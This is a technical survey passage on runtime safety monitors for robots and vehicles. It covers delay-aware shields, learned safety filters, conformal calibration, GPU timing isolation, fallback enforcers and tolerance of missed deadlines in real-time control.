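Suppose the ledge robot's observations arrive one step late. The latest one shows the robot seven cells from the ledge at speed 1, and the agent has since held that speed. The robot is now six cells away, or five if it slid. Speeding up is safe at six cells but not at five, so the shield forbids it. A shield that ignored the delay would use the entry for seven cells and let the robot speed up.

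Sometimes no single action is safe in every state the system might be in. A vehicle might need to steer left in one and right in another. The design program prevents this by also forbidding the earlier action that would have created the uncertainty. It solves the game first without a delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the agent cannot stay safe from a given state when the delay is short, it cannot do so when the delay is longer, so the program discards that state before increasing the delay.

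The table now needs an entry for each combination of a state and a sequence of recent actions. With three actions and a delay of three steps, there are 27 sequences per state. For the model with two cars, that is about 31 million entries, or 12 MB instead of 0.4 MB. Cano Córdoba also describes a version that stores fewer actions. Its table is smaller, but it has to allow for anything the agent might have done in the steps it does not store, which makes it more conservative.

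### Driving tests with delayed data

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a driving program they had made more reckless. The car approached a junction at the same time as another car in one test, and a crosswalk with pedestrians in the other. The shield's model overestimated acceleration, underestimated braking, and assumed that a pedestrian could move 1 m in any direction per half-second step. With a delay of three steps, a pedestrian could therefore be up to 3 m from the observed position.

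The shields started braking earlier as the delay grew. With no delay, the car at the junction braked continuously until it was out of danger. With longer delays, the shield switched on and off several times, because the worst case it allowed for often did not occur. The shields prevented collisions in every situation tested at the junction, and the car never broke the safety rule at the crosswalk.

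The pedestrian tests occasionally reached states for which the shield had no safe action stored. The team attributes this to rounding in the model, which, for example, records the car's distance in 2 m intervals, although a car at 1 m/s moves only 0.5 m per step. The car stayed safe in these cases, but the guarantee did not cover them.

The time needed to calculate the shields rose steeply with the delay.

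| Delay | Junction shield | Pedestrian shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

These calculations happen before the car drives, but they limit how finely the model can divide time. Adding the last step of delay multiplied the calculation time by about 3.5. At that rate, computing the pedestrian shield for a delay of six steps would take nearly an hour and a half. If the model used the delivery robot's 50 ms control period, a delay of 1.5 s would be 30 steps, and three actions could form about 200 trillion sequences. Longer steps keep the table manageable, but the car may then wait up to half a second for the next decision, covering 5 m at 10 m/s.

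A simpler test measured how much a delay reduces performance. A robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it at random. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The post-shield here replaces an unsafe action with the one expected to leave the robot furthest from any unsafe state.

| Delay | Treasures, pre-shield | Treasures, post-shield | Interventions, pre-shield | Interventions, post-shield |
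|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 42.5 | 117.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 36.0 | 34.3 | 150.4 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 34.6 | 31.5 | 160.1 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 30.2 | 26.8 | 182.2 | 122.0 |

With the pre-shield, a delay of three steps reduced the score by 40%, and more than two-thirds of that loss came from the first step. The robot collected fewer treasures with the post-shield at every delay, but this shield also intervened less often because its replacement actions moved the robot further from danger.

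### Controlling when an action happens

The shields described so far decide which action is safe at each step. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) introduced timed shields, which also enforce when actions occur. Its models include clocks that run continuously and restart at certain events.

Bloem and colleagues give the example of a light that must stay on for at least one time unit and at most five. If the controller tries to switch it off after half a unit, a timed post-shield blocks the command. If the controller has done nothing by the end of the fifth unit, the shield switches the light off itself, which they call a "last-chance" action. A timed pre-shield instead sends the controller a list of permitted actions, which may include waiting. Once waiting is no longer on the list, the controller must act immediately.

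A timed shield can therefore compensate for a late controller, but the model assumes that the shield itself responds instantly. Engineers have to set each time limit earlier by the shield's worst-case response time, or the last-chance action will also be late.

After correcting a fault, a timed post-shield must also decide when to return control to the controller. It can observe the controller's outputs but not its internal state. Bloem and colleagues describe a shield that can sometimes guarantee a return within a fixed time, provided the controller has only one temporary fault of a known type. The shield tracks every state in which that fault could have left the controller and waits until they all match its own state. The number of faults to track can grow exponentially, so the shield may be too large to compute.

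The team tested timed post-shields without this guarantee on simulated convoys of cars. A learned controller tried to keep the cars close together but more than 5 m apart while the leading car accelerated and braked at random. Without a shield, the controller for two cars crashed in 703 of 1,000 runs, the one for six cars in none, and the one for ten cars in 983. With a shield, none of the controllers crashed.

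For every convoy size, controllers that trained without the shield and received it afterwards scored higher than those that trained with it. With ten cars, the first group averaged 608 and the second 342, compared with 170 for controllers with no shield. This is the opposite of what *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* found, and Bloem and colleagues say more experiments are needed to explain it.

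## Neural-network monitors and the hardware they run on

A shield's table needs a finite model of the machine. A robot arm that observes its workspace through two cameras has no such model, and a rule such as "don't spill the milk" is hard to write as a formula. Designers can instead train a neural network to do the safety check. A network can also replace an exact calculation that takes too long. It only estimates the answer, but it does so in one pass, usually with the same amount of arithmetic for every input.

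### What a learned check estimates

Many learned monitors approximate a quantity from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating the recoverable set. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will have from then on if it always takes the safest action. It satisfies

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

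where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. If V is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. For the car in the braking example, V is 4 m at 10 m/s, because it can stop with 4 m to spare, and negative at 12 m/s.

Exact methods typically store V on a grid. Like a shield's table, the grid becomes too large when there are many variables. A network can learn to estimate V from examples of the machine's motion, and it can take a camera image as input instead of a list of state variables.

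A proof about a stored region covers every state in it, whereas testing a network gives only an error rate for the tested conditions. If N independent tests contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. A monitor that runs 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour, so showing that it averages less than one error an hour takes about 216,000 independent tests without an error. Even then, the result may not hold for objects or lighting that the tests did not include.

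### A filter that takes written rules

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a safety filter that receives its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". They tested it on a simulated robot arm with a 50 ms control period. The filter uses part of π0.5, the robot model from the two earlier robot-arm studies, to convert two camera images, the rule and the arm's position into a list of 2,048 numbers.

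Two much smaller networks, a critic and an actor, use this list. The critic estimates the value V that would result if the arm carried out the proposed action and then acted as safely as possible. The actor produces the action it estimates to be safest. If the critic's estimate is below a threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action.

The filter has two versions. With direct switching, the arm carries out the actor's action. The sampling version generates many candidate actions, some from the actor and some by slightly varying the proposed action. The critic evaluates them all, and the filter chooses the acceptable candidate closest to the proposal. The table gives average times over 100 steps for a task in which the arm picks up a block and places it elsewhere, with 200 candidates in the sampling version.

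| Part of the filter | Average time |
|---|---|
| Convert the images, rule and arm position | 42.4 ms |
| Critic, for one action | 0.4 ms |
| Actor, for one action | 0.4 ms |
| Whole filter with direct switching | 43.3 ms |
| Whole filter with sampling | 219.4 ms |

Sampling takes more than four times the control period. The simulator paused until the filter finished, so this delay did not affect the results. A real arm would keep moving during the check, and at the simulated arm's top speed of 5 cm per period it would cover about 22 cm.

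Direct switching fits within the period but leaves less than 7 ms for everything else. These times come from a data-centre graphics processor, which is far more powerful than most computers on robots. The arm's controllers were simple hand-written programs that took less than 0.5 ms, but a large learned controller would take much longer.

The next table compares the two versions over 50 scenes per task. In the stacking tasks, the arm had to pick up coloured blocks in a given order. The team placed the blocks so that the unfiltered controller always chose the wrong one first.

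| Task | Measure | No filter | Sampling | Direct switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a block | Runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 44% |
| Place a block | Runs completed | 100% | 40% | 46% |
| Wipe a table | Runs with a collision | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| Wipe a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 5% |
| Stack three blocks | Correct order | 0% | 80% | 86% |
| Stack three blocks | Runs completed | 0% | 52% | 33% |
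| Stack four blocks | Correct order | 0% | 64% | 36% |
| Stack four blocks | Runs completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 scenes, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. Direct switching, the faster version, was about as safe as sampling in the first three tasks. But it completed fewer three-block stacks and chose the wrong block far more often when there were four blocks.

Neither version comes close to guaranteeing safety, and better cameras would solve only part of the problem. Even when the simulator gave the sampling version the exact position of every object, the arm collided in 46% of the placing runs and 48% of the wiping runs. The camera-based filter also performed worse with unfamiliar objects. In a separate test where the controller drove the arm straight at the object named in the rule, the arm hit it in 26% of runs with objects from the filter's training and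 52% of runs with new ones.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise failures directly. They showed eleven models 250 images of failures and 250 of safe scenes. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the failures. Two models classified every scene as safe and so were 50% accurate. The team therefore trained its critic with distances from the simulator instead of these models' answers.

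A vision-language model can also write a monitor instead of acting as one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) describes a method in which the model generates a program that checks the robot's constraints. A short program could run in every cycle without the large model, and engineers could analyse its running time.

### What calibration can restore

Conformal calibration turns a record of past errors into a margin that holds with a stated probability. Engineers collect n prediction errors from data that the predictor has not seen and sort them from smallest to largest. They then choose an acceptable miss rate α and take the error in position

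k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. The probability that it is no larger than the chosen error, the kth smallest, is therefore at least 1 − α. With 500 errors and a miss rate α of 10%, k is 451, and 451/501 is just over 90%. The method works for any predictor, including a neural network, but an inaccurate predictor gets a larger margin.

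Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, applied this method to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Most of the controllers in their tests were learned. A simple physical model predicts both cars' speeds and the gap between them 0.1 s later, and the filter changes the controller's command if the predicted gap is too small. The required gap is 3 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 s, so the safety margin is

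h = g − 3 − 1.5v

where g is the gap and v is the car's speed. Calibration gave an error limit of 0.092, which combines errors in the gap in metres and the speeds in metres per second. An error of this size can change h by at most √(1 + 1.5²) = 1.8 times as much. If the filter requires a predicted margin of at least 0.166 m, the car will therefore keep the required gap in the next step with a probability of at least 90%.

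If the probability of any outcome on the road can differ from its probability in calibration by up to ε, this guarantee falls to 1 − α − ε. Zhou and colleagues did not estimate ε. Their physical model assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. When that car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed changes by 0.4 m/s in one step. The largest errors were close to this value, between 0.40 and 0.41, and more than four times the limit. The calibrated margin was therefore too small for braking by the car ahead, when the driver most needs it.

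The guarantee also covers only a single step and holds only on average across all situations. A 90% guarantee allows a miss in one step out of ten, and the simulated drives lasted up to 500 steps. Lower miss rates need much more data. For a miss rate of one in a million, the formula gives a usable limit only with at least 999,999 recorded errors.

Finally, the filter has to find a command that meets the margin. In 90,000 steps, the version closest to the theory resorted to full braking 1,224 times. In 812 of these steps, no command satisfied the constraints, and in the other 412, the solver failed to find one that did.

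The team timed three other versions on the same hardware. "Adaptive" enlarges the calibrated margin after large errors and checks each command against up to four models of the car, chosen for their recent accuracy. "Envelope" uses a larger fixed margin. "Robust" has no calibrated margin but applies a barrier condition to all eight models, which differ in the car's weight, the slope of the road and how strongly the car responds to commands.

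| Filter | Average time per step | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.434 ms | 161 of 180 |
| Robust | 3.090 ms | 170 of 180 |
| Envelope | 4.082 ms | 164 of 180 |

A drive counts as safe if the gap never falls below the required distance. The times include the controller and the simulator. Adaptive was 21% faster than Robust, but even the slowest version used only about 4% of the 100 ms control period. A car at 30 m/s covers only 2 cm in the 0.66 ms that Adaptive saves, so the additional safe drives with Robust are probably worth more than the time saved.

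In a larger comparison of 2,400 drives, 94.3% were safe with Adaptive and 99.0% with Robust. No filtered car collided, while 904 of the drives without a filter ended in a collision. Calibration was not clearly better than tuning a margin by trial and error. In another test, 158 of 180 drives were safe with Adaptive and 162 with a fixed margin the team had tuned beforehand.

All these results come from simulations in which the filter received the exact state of both cars. The team did not test the filter on a car's computer, and the reported times are averages, not bounds. The proof does not cover Adaptive's updates.

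### A fast check and a slow one

A language model can help with hazards that designers did not anticipate. For example, a drone's sensors may confirm that it can land on a roof but miss that the roof is on fire. However, a large model may take seconds to answer, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that such delays can make a correct decision useless.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) introduced a two-speed design called AESOP in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. In every cycle, a fast check looks for anything unusual. A slower language model runs only if the check finds something, and it then assesses whether the situation is dangerous and chooses a response.

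The fast check uses a small language model to convert a description of the scene into a list of numbers called an embedding. Scenes with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The check compares the current embedding with stored ones from normal operation and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different. It ran 20 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots, and was 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet. It also detected anomalies more accurately than GPT-4 did with step-by-step reasoning.

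The alarm threshold determines how often the slow model runs. If 5% of normal scenes exceed the threshold, a check that runs 20 times a second produces one false alarm a second on average. Limiting this to one an hour would require a threshold that only one normal scene in 72,000 exceeds, and engineers would need at least that many recorded scenes to set it. If a dangerous scene looks normal to the fast check, the slow model never assesses it.

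While the slow model is working, the machine has to keep every possible response available. Suppose the reply takes at most K time steps and can either let the machine continue or send it to one of d recovery regions, such as alternative landing sites. The planner doesn't know which reply will come, so the first K commands must be the same for all of them. Let Rᵢ be the set of states from which the machine can still safely reach region i. If the alarm comes at step t, the machine must stay safe for the next K steps and then be in a state x for which

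x(t + K) ∈ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ R_d

The planner therefore has to look more than K steps ahead, because the recovery may start only after the reply. An alarm can come at any time, so such a plan must also exist before the alarm.

For example, suppose a drone has enough charge to fly for 40 s at 5 m/s. Its planned landing site is 100 m ahead, a spare site is 130 m behind, and the slow model needs 8 s to reply. If the drone flies on while it waits, it will be 170 m from the spare site with enough charge for only 160 m. If it hovers instead, using charge at the same rate, it can still reach either site when the reply arrives.

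If braking is the only response, the slow model's delay is added to the usual braking condition. If the car in the braking example kept its speed of 10 m/s for another 2 s while it waited for a language model, it would need 34 m to stop instead of 14 m. With less than 34 m available, it would have to start slowing down before the model replied.

All of this depends on K being a true upper limit. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so longer answers take longer. Sinha and colleagues keep the length stable by requiring a strict answer format, and suggest a field test to find an upper bound on typical network delays. Such a test gives the longest time observed, not a WCET, and a lost connection could delay the reply indefinitely.

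*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents a method that does more of the slow work before the alarm. It starts with general descriptions of safe places, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone, and has suitable locations ready in advance, so after an alarm the robot only needs to plan a safe route to one of them.

Researchers have also applied the two-speed idea to the learned controllers themselves. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) combines a large model that occasionally updates a scene description with a small one that uses this description to produce actions frequently. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), the large model takes between 53 and 193 ms, depending on its size, but the fast part always takes about 50 ms.

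Splitting the controller in this way slightly reduced its success rate because the fast part used old information. Training the fast part on equally old information raised the rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points. A monitor whose fast check uses a slow model's output would probably need similar training.

### Why a fixed network takes varying amounts of time

A neural network may take longer on some runs than others, even when it does the same arithmetic each time. Other programs compete with it for memory and processor time. A graphics processor (GPU) usually has to wait for the main processor (CPU) to start each job. Processors also slow down when they get too hot or draw too much power.

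In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran the image-recognition network MobileNetV2 on the GPU and CPU of a small computer, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, with a time limit of 100 ms per image. On the GPU, the network took 10.6 ms on average and stayed below 11 ms at the 99th percentile, even when other programs kept the computer busy. The table shows the CPU times.

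| Other work on the computer | Average time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| 25% CPU load | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| 75% CPU load | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU, memory, disk and wireless load together | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

At 25% load, the average latency was a third of the limit, but more than 1% of images exceeded the limit. The network's answers stayed the same throughout, so an accuracy test would not have revealed these delays. The two versions also used different software and number formats, so the experiment does not show that the GPU alone made the difference. Its latency measurements do not establish an upper bound.

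### Dividing a GPU between programs

A GPU can also become unpredictable when several networks share it. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares three NVIDIA technologies for sharing a GPU. Multi-Process Service lets programs run at the same time but does not isolate them. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the computing units and the memory between programs. Green Contexts reserve computing units for each program but leave the memory shared.

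The team first ran each network alone and raised its rate until it started to miss deadlines. They then ran it at the highest rate that had passed their tests while a second copy ran at increasing rates on the same GPU. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, MIG kept late results close to zero for a medium-sized network. A large network still produced some late results when the second copy ran fast, so MIG did not isolate the programs completely.

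MIG was not available on the small Jetson computers, so the team tested Green Contexts there. On a Jetson Orin Nano, Green Contexts did not isolate the two networks well. With both networks running, the computer approached its 20 W power limit, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly dropped to about half. A slower clock delays all programs on the GPU, however well they are separated. On a Jetson AGX Orin, which has a higher power limit, the same division of computing units at a fixed clock speed drastically reduced late results.

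Swami found no such slowdown on a similar Jetson, even with up to four other programs using the GPU. That test ran MobileNetV2 only ten times a second, while the Orin Nano in the other study could run it up to 134 times a second. The lighter load may explain the difference.

Dividing a GPU also leaves less computing power for each program. The largest network could run once every 30 ms (33 times a second) with the whole Orin Nano GPU, but only once every 56 ms (18 times a second) with half of it. A monitor based on this network would fit a 50 ms control period only if it had the whole GPU. Martín and colleagues found these limits by testing, so GPU isolation reduced the variation in their experiments but did not give a proven bound.

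### Removing the CPU from each cycle

Even a network that has a GPU to itself may have to wait for the CPU. Normally the CPU detects new sensor data, starts the GPU's work, waits for the result and passes it on. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA team moved these steps to the GPU. The CPU starts a repeating program once, and the GPU then checks for new data, runs the network and sends the result without involving the CPU.

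In one test, five image-recognition networks ran with GPU-resident execution while other programs kept the CPU and memory busy. For comparison, the networks also ran in the usual way, with a CPU core reserved for starting the GPU's work. In that setup, EfficientNet-B0 typically took 0.83 ms, but a single rare stall increased the difference between its fastest and slowest runs to 97.99 ms. That stall would have made a monitor miss a 50 ms deadline. With GPU-resident execution, the difference was at most 0.086 ms for any of the five networks.

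The team also measured the delay between an event in front of a camera and its appearance on a screen. Jitter here means the difference between the shortest and longest delays.

| Method | Average delay | Longest delay | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU handles the data and starts each job | 24 ms | 35 ms | 22 ms |
| Data go straight to the GPU, but the CPU starts each job | 16.2 ms | 18.83 ms | 4.83 ms |
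| GPU-resident execution | 12.81 ms | 13.35 ms | 0.66 ms |

Jitter in the software part of this delay was 1.70 ms with the second method and 0.01 ms with the third. The longest total delay fell from 18.83 to 13.35 ms, so a car travelling at 10 m/s covers about 5 cm less during that delay.

The design needs a fixed clock speed, memory reserved in advance and a fixed share of the GPU. It does not control competition for the GPU's shared cache or memory bandwidth. In a test with ten programs on one GPU, 99.9% of runs took at most 0.05 ms, but the slowest took 0.40 ms. GPU-resident execution removes one major source of variation and makes timing analysis easier, but the reported worst cases are measured values and do not guarantee an upper limit.

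### Processors designed for predictable timing

Another approach is to build a processor whose cores cannot delay each other. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) presents such a design for running neural networks. Each core uses only its own private memory. A separate management core copies data between these memories and the main memory on a schedule that engineers fix before the program runs.

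Main memory access times still vary, so the timetable has to reserve the longest possible time for each transfer. If that limit is reliable, engineers can calculate a worst-case execution time (WCET) for each core and combine these into one for the whole network. This is a stronger result than the GPU studies offer, but it requires a network whose data always take the same path. A network that skips some calculations for easy images would need extra assumptions.

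So far, the team has tested the design only on a reconfigurable chip and only with matrix multiplication, the main operation in most neural networks. Times varied very little over 100 runs, but the fastest version took about 4.33 s to multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, or roughly 250 million multiplications a second. At that rate, MobileNetV2, which needs about 300 million multiplications per image, would take more than a second per image, compared with 10.6 ms on the Jetson's GPU. A purpose-built chip could be much faster than the prototype. Kirschner and colleagues have not yet built the software to schedule a complete network, and they report no WCET for one.

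## What happens when a check misses its deadline

None of the neural-network monitors described so far has a proven WCET. Even a check with a proven bound can run late if the hardware fails or an assumption behind the bound is wrong. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the machine will do if a check has not finished by its deadline.

### Four possible defaults

Suppose a drone is flying at 2 m/s towards a virtual fence 0.5 m away. It can slow down at 5 m/s², so it needs 0.4 m to stop, and it covers 0.1 m in each 50 ms control period. Suppose also that a car is driving at 10 m/s in traffic, with another car 8 m behind it. The table shows what each machine does if its check runs late.

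| Default | Drone near the fence | Car in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the learned controller's command | Crosses the fence if the command is to fly on | Hits the car ahead if the controller has not noticed it braking |
| Repeat the last command | Stops at the fence after one late check, crosses it after two | Keeps its speed and steering even if the traffic slows or the road bends |
| Send a stored command | Stops 0.1 m inside the fence | Brakes, and the car behind may hit it |
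| Start the backup controller | Stops or turns away, if the backup is ready in time | Brakes and steers to suit the traffic, if the backup is ready in time |

If a check misses its deadline and the system runs the learned controller's command anyway, the machine is unprotected for that cycle. Agarwal and Raghunathan's robot-arm filter lets the controller's command through when its optimisation problem has no solution.

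Repeating the last command is the simplest default, because the motors already hold it. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) assumes this default in its analysis of late control tasks. The last command passed a check, but that check usually covered only one period. Black-Box Simplex avoids this problem by verifying a sequence of commands in advance.

A stored command takes almost no time to send, but it is the same in every situation. A backup controller can respond to the current situation, but designers have to reserve time before the deadline for it to read the state and calculate a command.

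### When stopping causes harm

Stopping, the obvious stored command for many machines, can cause a collision. If the car in the example brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 10 m. Suppose a driver 8 m behind is also travelling at 10 m/s, reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. That driver needs 20 m to stop but has only 18 m, so the cars collide.

Braking at 2 m/s² would prevent this collision, but the car would then need 25 m to stop and would hit an obstacle 11 m ahead. No fixed braking command is safe in both situations, because the car must brake at more than 4.5 m/s² to stop within 11 m, and the driver behind can avoid it only if it brakes at less than 4.2 m/s².

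*Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Moreno, 2019) shows the same conflict with two small drones. One rule kept each drone inside a virtual fence, and another kept the drones a minimum distance apart. When the first drone approached the second, the monitor pushed the second away until it reached the fence. The second drone then stopped there if the fence rule had priority, and the two came too close together, but it left the fenced area if the separation rule had priority.

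Some machines cannot stop. The simulated F-16s in the Black-Box Simplex tests could not hover, so their first stored sequence was to fly in circles.

### A safe command just before the deadline

De Niz, Andersson and Moreno, whose fenced drone used the Z3 solver to check commands, distinguish two problems that a slow task can cause. It can take processor time from other tasks and make them late, and its own command can arrive late. Limiting the task's processor time solves only the first problem. When the operating system pauses the task at that limit, the other tasks run on time, but the motors still have no new command.

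To solve the second problem, de Niz, Andersson and Moreno added a temporal enforcer, a short piece of verified code that sends a simple safe command just before the deadline. The task's time budget is

B = C + E

where C is the WCET that the designers state for the normal task and E is the WCET of the enforcer. If the task has not finished after using C of processor time, the operating system pauses it and runs the enforcer for at most E.

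The 33 ms check from the scheduling example runs every 50 ms and shares the processor with two control tasks that together take 3 ms in every 10 ms. Suppose the enforcer needs 1 ms, so B is 34 ms. In one cycle, the check needs 40 ms of processor time instead of 33 ms.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The cycle starts, and the control tasks run first |
| 3 ms | The check reads the sensors and starts work |
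| 48 ms | The check has used its 33 ms, and the operating system pauses it |
| 49 ms | The enforcer has sent the command to hover |
| 50 ms | The next cycle starts with a new time budget, and the control tasks run first |
| 53 ms | The old check resumes |
| 60 ms | The old check finishes |

The schedulability test has to use B instead of C. If the enforcer needed 2 ms, it would still finish by the 50 ms deadline, but if it needed 3 ms, the response time would jump to 54 ms.

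The result that arrives at 60 ms uses sensor data from 3 ms. In those 57 ms, a drone flying at 2 m/s could have moved 11 cm. It has also received a command to hover, which the check did not account for. A result of "safe" may therefore no longer be true.

De Niz, Andersson and Moreno let the designers of each application decide how to handle late results. The safest general rule is to discard them. Designers can also stop the old check at 48 ms instead of resuming it, which leaves the next cycle's whole budget for a check with new data.

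In the team's experiment, a person steered the drone with a game controller. The team considered this a fair substitute for a learned controller because designers cannot model either one's commands in advance. When Z3 took too long, the enforcer made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence. The enforcer intervened less often as the team improved the stored results that sped up Z3. The paper does not report how many checks were late or by how much, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliable it is.

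### Protecting the fallback

A temporal enforcer is useless if the fault that delays the check also disables the enforcer. In the first design, the check and the enforcer depended on the same operating system. *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (De Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) moves the enforcer into a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and controls its access to the hardware. The learned controller can then run on an ordinary operating system such as Linux, even though Linux is too complex to verify.

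The design protects four things:

- **Processor time.** The enforcer can interrupt any task in the operating system, and none of them can interrupt the enforcer.
- **The timer.** The hypervisor has its own hardware timer, which the operating system cannot change or switch off.
- **The path to the actuators.** In each period, the motors receive exactly one command, either from the check or from the enforcer. Protected code discards any command that arrives late.
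- **The fallback code.** The operating system cannot alter the memory that holds the enforcer. The hypervisor also starts first, so the enforcer runs even if the operating system never does.

The hypervisor also protects the safety check's code, but it cannot protect the check from delay, because the check has to wait for the learned controller's command and a faulty controller may never send one. The enforcer needs no input from the controller.

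The timer must leave enough time for the enforcer to finish. De Niz and colleagues set it to the deadline minus the enforcer's worst-case response time. Several tasks may have their own enforcers, which run one at a time without interruption, so the response time includes any wait for another enforcer to finish. If an enforcer needs 1 ms and may have to wait 2 ms, a task with a 50 ms deadline needs a timer that goes off at 47 ms. *Mixed-Trust Scheduling*, by De Niz, Andersson and colleagues, calls this choice a rule of thumb. This timer setting gives the normal task as much time as possible but may delay lower-priority tasks.

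The enforcer sends its command without reading the machine's state, so the command must be safe from every state that the monitor treats as recoverable. If a car's stored command is to brake hard, the monitor has to prevent any situation where the car behind is too close. That may be impossible in dense traffic, where a backup controller that reads the current state would be more useful. That controller and the sensor readings it uses need the same protection as the enforcer.

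To test the design, the team crashed the operating system on a Raspberry Pi 3 running two tasks. All normal work stopped, but both enforcers continued to run in every period. Even so, the task with a two-second period went almost two periods without output, from its last normal output at 4.08 s to its first enforcer output at 8.06 s, because the normal task had finished early in its period and the enforcer always runs near the end.

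A latency budget has to include the longest possible gap between commands. With a 50 ms period, a command may stay in force for almost 100 ms even though the machine receives one in every period. A drone flying at 2 m/s would travel almost 20 cm in that time.

The team also connected real flight computers to a simulated drone that received a new velocity command every 50 ms. The enforcers kept the drone from failing after temporary faults and permanent crashes. A video on the team's *mixed trust* project page shows a drone that keeps hovering after its operating system crashes.

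This protection makes it harder to schedule tasks. In tests with random sets of ten tasks, some sets failed the schedulability test once they needed just over 20% of the processor's time, whereas ordinary rate-monotonic scheduling guarantees every deadline up to 69%. These failures occur mainly because a task with a very short period may have to wait for the enforcers of all the other tasks. The design used only one of the Raspberry Pi's cores, so it did not have to handle interference between cores.

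### Timing conditions in SOTER

A monitor can finish its check on time and still fail if the backup controller starts late. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a programming framework for robots. Each SOTER module follows the Simplex architecture. Its decision module runs every Δ seconds, and the main and backup controllers must each run at least that often.

The decision module gives control to the backup if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of its recoverable set within 2Δ. The window is 2Δ because the next decision may be Δ away, and the backup may then take up to another Δ to send its first command.

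Three further conditions apply to the backup and to the inner region in which the untrusted controller may take over again:

- From any recoverable state, the backup must keep the robot in the recoverable set indefinitely.
- The backup must eventually bring the robot into the inner region and keep it there for at least Δ.
- From the inner region, the robot must remain recoverable for 2Δ whatever commands it receives.

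Desai and colleagues prove that a module meeting these conditions keeps the robot safe. Their only assumption about the untrusted controller is that its commands come from a known set.

A longer Δ gives the programs more time but makes the module more conservative. Suppose a drone's distance from the edge of its recoverable set can shrink at up to 5 m/s. The backup may have to take over up to 0.5 m from the edge if Δ is 50 ms, and up to 2 m from it if Δ is 200 ms.

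Δ can differ between hazards. The team's drone had one module to prevent collisions and another to prevent a flat battery. The battery module used a longer Δ because charge falls slowly. Its backup landed the drone because hovering would have kept draining the battery.

The drone finished a short test route in 10 s with only the untrusted controller, which sometimes caused collisions. It took 14 s with SOTER and 24 s with only the backup controller.

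The team then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 km. The untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. Backups took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the backup, but the operating system had not run it in time. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 successful interventions, about a quarter of the necessary interventions came too late.

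The software broke the proof's timing conditions, so these crashes do not contradict the proof. The team used ordinary operating-system timers and believes a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but it did not repeat the test with one.

### How many misses a machine can tolerate

Many machines can cope with an occasional late command. A system is weakly hard if it can tolerate a limited pattern of missed deadlines, such as at most m in any k consecutive cycles. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) describes a vehicle throttle controller that runs 20 times a second and can miss at most three deadlines in any 20 cycles. Unlike a soft deadline, a limit of this kind can support a proof, and *SAW* (2020), a tool for analysing weakly hard systems, checks whether a machine stays safe under a given limit.

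Engineers can also use this tolerance deliberately. *REPOSE* (2026) lets control tasks miss a limited number of deadlines so that security checks can run when a task behaves abnormally.

The effect of a miss depends partly on what happens to the late result. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) warns that some earlier proofs for lost network messages do not apply to results that arrive late. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues compare several ways to handle a late control task. The system can repeat the last command or send zero. It can also either abandon the late calculation, or let it finish and skip the next one. In most of their examples, repeating the last command kept the machine closer to its intended path than sending zero did. Letting the late calculation finish did not give the best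 result in any example.

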